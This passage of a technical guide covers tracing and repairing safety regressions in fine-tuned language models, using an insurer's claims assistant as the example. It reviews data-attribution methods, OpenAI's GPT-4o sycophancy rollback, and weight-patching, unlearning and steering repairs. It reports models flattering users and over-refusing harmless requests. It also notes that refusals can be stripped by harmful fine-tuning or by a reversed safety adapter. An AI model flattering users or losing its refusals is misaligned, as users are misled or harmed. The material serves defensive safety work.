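| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
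|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt scores on maths, instruction-following or over-refusal, but swapping the labels slightly lowered the maths score. The five highest-ranked pairs involved crude or sexual fiction and mockery of real people, so a filter for topics such as weapons or fraud would have missed them. The experiment shows that the 30,000 pairs together caused much of the behaviour, but some may have been harmless.

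The same ranking method failed on Olmo 3's sycophancy, which did not fall when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 high-ranked pairs. The removed pairs may still have contributed, because the remaining pairs could have had the same effect. The researchers found that about 75,000 random strong-against-weak pairs were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy. If the filter had removed pairs evenly from the whole dataset, about 96,000 of that type would have remained. When a signal is this widespread, a team learns more by training on each source alone, or by replacing the model that wrote the answers, than by deleting individual examples.

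*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests several ranking methods on 25,000 SFT examples, with random removal as the control, and finds that filtering works much worse than expected. A team should therefore plan for retraining even when a ranking looks convincing.

Training settings, as well as data, can cause a safety regression. Blank and colleagues trained 24 models on sets of 25,000 strong-against-weak pairs, using a low β and a high learning rate. All 24 were less sycophantic than two models trained on sets of the same size with Olmo 3's own settings.

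### Other tracing methods and their costs

Goodfire compared the cost of three ways to rank the Olmo 2 data. The table adds the other methods and lists what each method needs from the lineage record.

| Method | Needs | Cost | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Checkpoints before and after the stage, every example | 12 GPU-hours (about $30), plus building the probe | Examples that resemble the change in behaviour |
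| Influence estimates | A checkpoint, every example, the training loss | 128 GPU-hours (about $320) | Examples whose updates favour the failure |
| Judge model | The text of every example | About $500 | Examples where the preferred answer looks more harmful |
| Source tags | The source of every example, recorded before training | Training on each example at least twice | The dataset an answer seems to come from |
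| Refusal directions | Checkpoints before and after, test prompts | Low, with no retraining | Changes in how the model processes harmful requests |
| Controlled retraining | The earlier checkpoint, data, code, settings and seed | About 40 GPU-hours per run for a 7B model | Whether a particular change alters behaviour |

**Probe.** Goodfire took prompts that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered, and ran both responses through the SFT checkpoint. It subtracted the average internal representation of the refusals from that of the harmful answers to get a direction for the change in behaviour. For each training pair, it subtracted the representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one to get a direction for that pair. It then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two directions. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen this way worked better than using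 either of the other two rankings, but those did better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs.

**Influence estimates.** These approximate how much one training example shaped a particular answer, as Ai2 explains in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). A simple version compares two gradients:

```
change in test loss ≈ −η (g_example · g_test)
```

Here g_example is the gradient of the loss on the training example, g_test is the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer, and η is the learning rate. If the dot product is positive, a small training step on the example lowers the loss on the harmful answer, which makes that answer more likely. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, warn that such estimates require a lot of computation for large models and can become unstable when the data and training objective change between stages.

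**Source tags.** DebugLM, a method from Mo and colleagues, trains a model to output a tag identifying the training dataset behind an answer. Each training example appears once in its normal form and once with a special debugging token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. Developers can then add the token to a prompt to get a tag along with the answer. On new questions from five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models gave the right tag about 96% of the time.

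A separate classifier with a billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%, without any change to how the main model was trained. The tags worked better when answers were a single letter, which gave the outside methods too little text to work with. But the datasets covered very different subjects, including invented authors, medical advice and hazardous knowledge, so a model could often choose the right tag from the subject of the question. Mo and colleagues did not remove a tagged dataset and retrain to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The insurer could therefore use a tag to choose which dataset to investigate, but would still have to test whether that dataset caused the failure.

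**Refusal directions.** A team can add increasing amounts of a refusal direction to a model's internal representations and plot how often the model refuses. If the fine-tuned model needs much more of the direction than the starting model to refuse as often, or no longer responds to it, training has changed how that direction affects its answers. Bhalla and colleagues used these curves to work out why one of their repairs performed poorly, and found that the repair had weakened the refusal direction's effect, even when they recalculated the direction from the repaired model.

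*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* follows similar directions across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. Following these directions can help show when a model's internal processing changed, but it doesn't identify the data responsible. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much safety was lost, so the insurer shouldn't treat a shift by itself as an explanation.

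### When only the final weights are available

A team deploying someone else's fine-tune can still reproduce the failure and rule out the judge, the template and quantization as causes. If it knows the parent model, it can run the same prompts on both models to check whether the fine-tune inherited the failure. It can also subtract the parent's weights from the fine-tune's and add half the difference back to the parent. If harmful compliance rises steadily as the team adds more of the difference, the fine-tuning is responsible, although this test doesn't show which data or settings caused the harm.

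A related model is a poor substitute for the missing checkpoints. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the final Tülu 3 8B model give in to pressure. Using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error left after accounting for answers given without pressure. Using a model trained differently from the same pretrained base removed only 19%. A team therefore has to look for weak points in the model it deploys.

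A team without the original training data can test a theory about it by fine-tuning the parent model on similar public examples. If harmless customer messages produce the same failures, such messages could have caused the regression, but the original team may have used different data. Source tags help only if the original team built them in, because DebugLM can't add them to a finished model. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

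## Rolling back, retraining or patching the model

Finding the cause of a safety regression can take days. If the faulty model is already answering customers, the insurer has to contain the problem before repairing the model. It can return everyone to the previous version, switch off one function such as approving payments, or have its staff handle some subjects.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of the rollback. GPT-4o is a closed model, but a team running an open-weight model would follow much the same steps. The date comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

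| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Started a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

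Before release, OpenAI's evaluation datasets showed no serious problem with the update, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

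The user trial was a weak check on flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people may rate flattering answers highly. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the same kind of rating, so the trial could have favoured the behaviour that training had encouraged.

The two accounts differ on the cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published first, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account added that changes to feedback, memory and data freshness had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy, which separate tests of each change would not have revealed.

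Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The insurer could similarly let any tester file a written objection, which the person approving the release must answer.

### What a rollback needs

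Keeping the old weights is not enough. To restore an earlier version, the insurer needs:

- the adapter and its exact parent model, in the quantized form that served customers;
- the tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings;
- the guard model with its version and settings;
- the serving software, including the cache precision;
- the tool definitions, and a claims database that the old version can still read and write;
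- the documents the assistant searched, or a snapshot of them;
- the test results and approval for that version;
- enough computing capacity to load the old version while the new one is still running;
- instructions that staff have rehearsed, and the name of someone who can order the rollback at any hour.

Before switching back, the insurer should run the failing prompts on the old version, because the fault may have been present for several releases. It should also close open conversations or remove the faulty answers from them. Otherwise the restored model will have those answers in its context and may continue in the same way.

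Changing the system prompt is faster than a rollback, as it was for OpenAI, but it creates an untested configuration. It may also just make the model refuse more requests of every kind. The insurer should use the changed prompt only until the rollback is complete.

### Retraining

Retraining is the best repair when the insurer knows the cause of the fault and still has the data, code and starting model. The insurer returns to the last checkpoint before the fault, corrects the data or setting responsible, and repeats the training from there. Unlike a patch, which only counteracts the fault's effects, this removes the cause. The same run can also include safety examples or another training-time defence. Retraining usually takes hours of computing, and the result can vary with the random seed.

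A team can also train a finished model further without its original data. In their telecoms study, Djuhera and colleagues repaired Llama-3-8B-Tele-it, a public model trained on a large collection of telecoms documents and then on instructions without dedicated safety examples. Before the repair, it gave unsafe answers to 78.2% of the harmful requests in DirectHarm. One more epoch of training on instruction data with 2,500 safety examples reduced this to 15.5%, and accuracy on three telecoms tests fell by about one point.

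### Adding a safety difference to the weights

Task arithmetic repairs a finished model by adding the difference between two other models' weights:

```
θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α (θ_safer − θ_less_safe)
```

The model being patched and the two models used to make the patch must have the same architecture and should descend from the same starting model. The number α sets the strength of the patch. Seth and colleagues made their patch by giving the starting model extra preference training for safety, then subtracting the original weights from the result. RESTA instead trains the starting model on harmful answers until it stops refusing, then subtracts the resulting weights from the original ones.

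Take one weight that is 0.50 in the starting model and 0.44 after harmful training. The safety difference is 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06. If task training moved the weight to 0.47, the patch gives:

| α | Repaired weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 + 0.06 = 0.53 |

A half-strength patch returns the weight to its original value of 0.50, and a full-strength patch overshoots it. But the change from 0.50 to 0.47 may have helped with the task, in which case even the half-strength patch undoes some of what the model learned.

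The addition takes seconds once both models exist. Making the less safe model also takes little compute. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used 500 harmful examples and three epochs. The team should delete the unsafe model or restrict access to it after calculating the difference.

Zhou and colleagues found that RESTA could greatly reduce a model's accuracy on the task it was fine-tuned for. In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, RESTA cut accuracy from 63% to 25% while raising refusals on AdvBench only from 4% to 33%. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 68% to 63% and refusals rose from 20% to 94%.

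LSSF, their own method, adds only part of the safety difference. It runs the starting model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, finds the main directions in each layer's output, and discards the parts of the difference outside those directions. Both models then refused every AdvBench request, and their accuracy at sorting questions was 64% for Llama and 68% for Qwen. That task is easy, and other researchers have found that safety and capability updates overlap, so the method may separate the two less cleanly on harder tasks.

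### Repairing selected layers

Safe LoRA changes only the adapter layers that seem to conflict with the model's safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, designed it to need no data and no further training. The inputs are the adapter, the starting model and the pretrained model. For each layer, where ΔW is the adapter's update, the method calculates:

```
V = W_starting − W_pretrained
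C = V Vᵀ / |V|
if cosine(ΔW, C ΔW) < τ:
    replace ΔW with C ΔW
```

V is the change that instruction and safety training made to the layer, and |V| is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying by C keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along V. A low cosine means that little of the original update lies along V, which Hsu and colleagues treat as a sign of danger.

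V also contains everything else the model learned after pretraining, such as how to hold a conversation. But Hsu and colleagues got very similar harmfulness scores when they used a model trained on harmful examples instead of the pretrained model, so the pretrained model seems adequate.

SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, applies the same test but repairs a failing layer differently. It mixes the update with the matching layer of a safe adapter, which the team trains on up to 2,500 public safety examples:

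```
ΔW_merged = α ΔW + (1 − α) ΔW_safe
```

Suppose V is the column (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the threshold τ is 0.7. For SafeMERGE, let α be 0.7 and the safe update be (0.5, 1.0).

| Task update | C ΔW | Cosine | After Safe LoRA | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.89 | unchanged | unchanged |
| (2, −1) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.18 | (0.24, 0.32) | (1.55, −0.40) |

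Safe LoRA shrinks the update in the layer that fails the test from a length of 2.24 to 0.40. SafeMERGE keeps more of the update, which may help preserve what the model learned about its task.

Both methods take little compute. Hsu and colleagues calculated C in less than a hundredth of a second on one GPU. SafeMERGE can run on a CPU, and a team can reuse the safe adapter for every fine-tune of the same starting model.

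The SafeMERGE experiments compared the methods on models trained on school maths. Each cell gives the share of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, then accuracy.

| Model | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3%, 73.8% | 28.3%, 78.2% | 11.9%, 74.2% | 15.1%, 77.9% | 8.8%, 78.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2%, 54.6% | 22.1%, 77.0% | 18.3%, 56.3% | 19.4%, 78.1% | 10.1%, 78.4% |

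RESTA removed most of what the models had learned about maths, while the selective methods kept it. SafeMERGE reduced the telecoms model's share of unsafe answers from 78.2% to 14.3%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 22.8%. Neither method requires further training of the repaired model, so both can work on a model that someone else trained.

SafeMERGE's developers ran these comparisons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who developed neither method, tested Safe LoRA in June 2026 and got less consistent results. Across four models and four tasks, they compared the most accurate ordinary checkpoint with two Safe LoRA checkpoints, the safest and the most accurate. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

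| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safest with Safe LoRA | Most accurate with Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4%, 10.8% | 46.3%, 6.0% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary one in 11 of the 16 combinations and more in five, although two of these differences were tiny. It was less accurate in 11 of the 16. Some of the largest apparent safety gains were on the multiple-choice questions, where the judge had misjudged incoherent answers. Safe LoRA restored some coherence there, so not all of the gain came from refusals.

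### Unlearning harmful answers

Unlearning trains the finished model to make particular answers less likely. It needs a forget set, which here contains harmful requests with the harmful answers, and a retain set of ordinary examples whose behaviour should stay the same. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses this loss on the forget set:

```
loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )
```

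Apart from the scaling factor, this is the DPO loss with the preferred answer left out. The frozen copy π_ref is the fine-tuned model before the repair. A simpler method, gradient ascent, pushes down the probability of harmful answers with the same force however unlikely they become, which can ruin the model's language. NPO multiplies that push by 2σ(β log π/π_ref). The multiplier starts at 1 and, with β = 0.1, falls to 0.09 once the log probability of an answer has dropped by 30.

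The loss on the forget set doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the team has to check that the model refuses clearly rather than producing garbled text. The retain set should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to limit over-refusal. The team also needs written examples of the harmful answers, which are easier to produce for forged invoices than for a vague tendency to flatter.

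NPO requires a training run, so it takes far more compute than adding a weight difference. The repair may also be temporary. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning can bring back hazardous behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. An insurer that updates its model every month would need to check for this each time.

### A detachable safety adapter

The safety adapter that Han and Takahashi developed at NICT can repair many fine-tunes of the same starting model. They estimate a safety direction for each layer of the starting model from about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. They scale it to length one, call it v, and calculate a patch for each weight matrix W that writes to the layer's output:

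```
ΔW = λ v (vᵀ W)
```

The patch has rank one, so the team can store it as a small LoRA adapter, attach it to any fine-tune in the family and detach it again. It multiplies the matrix's output along the safety direction v by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, an output of 5 along v becomes 6, but an output of 0.5 becomes only 0.6, so a fine-tune that has almost stopped producing this signal may benefit little. For the small models, extracting the directions took one to two minutes on a single older graphics processor.

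The table shows the average change after attaching the adapter to public fine-tunes. Higher scores are better, so a negative value under over-refusal means the models declined more harmless requests.

| Fine-tunes | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
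| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Safety improved on average in all four groups, but over-refusal also got worse in each. A different way of extracting and applying the direction raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points but worsened their over-refusal score by 21.8 points and their general ability score by 12.8.

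The patch also made some models worse overall, which the averages don't show. Vikhr-Instruct, which was already safer than its starting model, lost 4.8 points on over-refusal and gained only 0.5 on harmful requests. The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones, since Vikhr-Instruct's over-refusal score rose by 1.2 points when Han and Takahashi used everyday Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts.

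The measurements are rough. All three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of labels, and relying on one judge could change whether safety appeared to improve or worsen. In one case, the majority label changed even though both answers to a question about malware began with the same words. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, so gains on unfamiliar requests could be smaller. Anyone who obtains the adapter can also apply it with the opposite sign to weaken refusals.

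### Steering the model as it runs

Steering leaves the model's weights alone. A simple form adds a fixed amount of a refusal direction to the representation h at chosen layers as the model generates text:

```
h' = h + m v
```

The team needs pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find v, and serving software that lets it alter the model's representations. The team can turn steering off at once, but the protection disappears if anyone runs the weights without steering. Some methods steer only when a detector flags a request as harmful, which should reduce side effects if the detector is accurate.

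Han and Takahashi compared SafetyLock, a steering method, with RESTA and their own adapter on the eight small Llama models, using one fixed strength for each method.

| Method | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| NICT adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

SafetyLock made the models safer but much less useful. RESTA did far less damage here than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, tasks and patch strengths, so a team can't assume a published result will hold for its own model. General ability is a weak measure in this comparison because even the starting model scored only 16.9 out of 100.

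### SafeTune's comparison of repairs

Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to compare three kinds of repair on the same four combinations of model and training data. They report average refusal rates across seven sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and data | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | Retraining with a defence | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
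| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic did best where fine-tuning had done little damage. In the other three cases it recovered much of the loss in seconds, but the slower methods produced more refusals. Each result comes from one run, and SafeTune labels the exact method in the retraining column inconsistently.

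The medical case shows how much a patch's strength matters. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations, then calibrated three patches separately.

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
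| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMERGE recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals without reducing medical accuracy. RESTA slightly improved the HarmBench result but worsened the AdvBench result. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength evidently broke the model, leaving it with a refusal rate of 13.5% and medical accuracy of 20.7%. Random guessing would score about 25% on the medical test, which offers four answers per question.

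The repair times cover only the final calculation. Preparing the reference models, trying several strengths and testing the results would take much longer.

### Why a very high refusal rate can be a bad sign

In SafeTune's comparison, nine of the 12 repaired models refused more harmful requests than their starting model. This could be a real improvement, because the starting models had failed to refuse about a fifth of those requests. It could also mean that the repaired models refuse almost anything that looks suspicious.

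Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 3 along its refusal direction. Steering adds the same amount to every score:

| Request | No steering | Add 1.5 | Add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to stage a convincing car accident | 2.0, answers | 3.5, refuses | 5.0, refuses |
| How insurers detect staged accidents | 1.0, answers | 2.5, answers | 4.0, refuses |

Both strengths stop the harmful answer, so a test with only harmful requests can't distinguish them. The insurer should plot harmful compliance against over-refusal for several strengths and choose the weakest patch that meets its safety limit. If the refusal rate rises well above the starting model's, people should read the refused harmless requests before calling the repair a success.

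### Choosing a repair

The repairs a team can make depend on what it has access to. Seth and colleagues offer a similar guide, but they based it on models they had fine-tuned themselves and don't know whether it holds for models fine-tuned by others.

| What the team has | Try first | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and starting model | Correct the cause and retrain | Add safety examples or another training-time defence |
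| Fine-tuned weights and the reference models | SafeMERGE, or task arithmetic at low strength | NPO, or further training with safety examples |
| Fine-tuned weights only | NPO, with a copy of the model as its frozen reference | Steering, or a different model |
| Control of the serving software, with weights it may not change | A guard model, with steering if the software allows it | Switch off the affected function or replace the model |
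| Access through someone else's service | A guard model and a revised system prompt | Ask the provider for an earlier version, or change provider |

The insurer trained its own claims assistant, so it should roll back, find the cause and retrain. A patch makes sense if the earlier version has a serious fault of its own and customers can't wait for a new training run.

A repaired model is a new candidate and has to pass the whole release gate again, including the tests that the faulty version passed. The insurer should choose the patch strength using prompts that are not in the gate, so that the gate remains a fair test. It should then build the quantized copy and test that. The lineage record should include the patch file, its strength and the hashes of the models used to make it. The earlier version stays in service until the repaired model passes.
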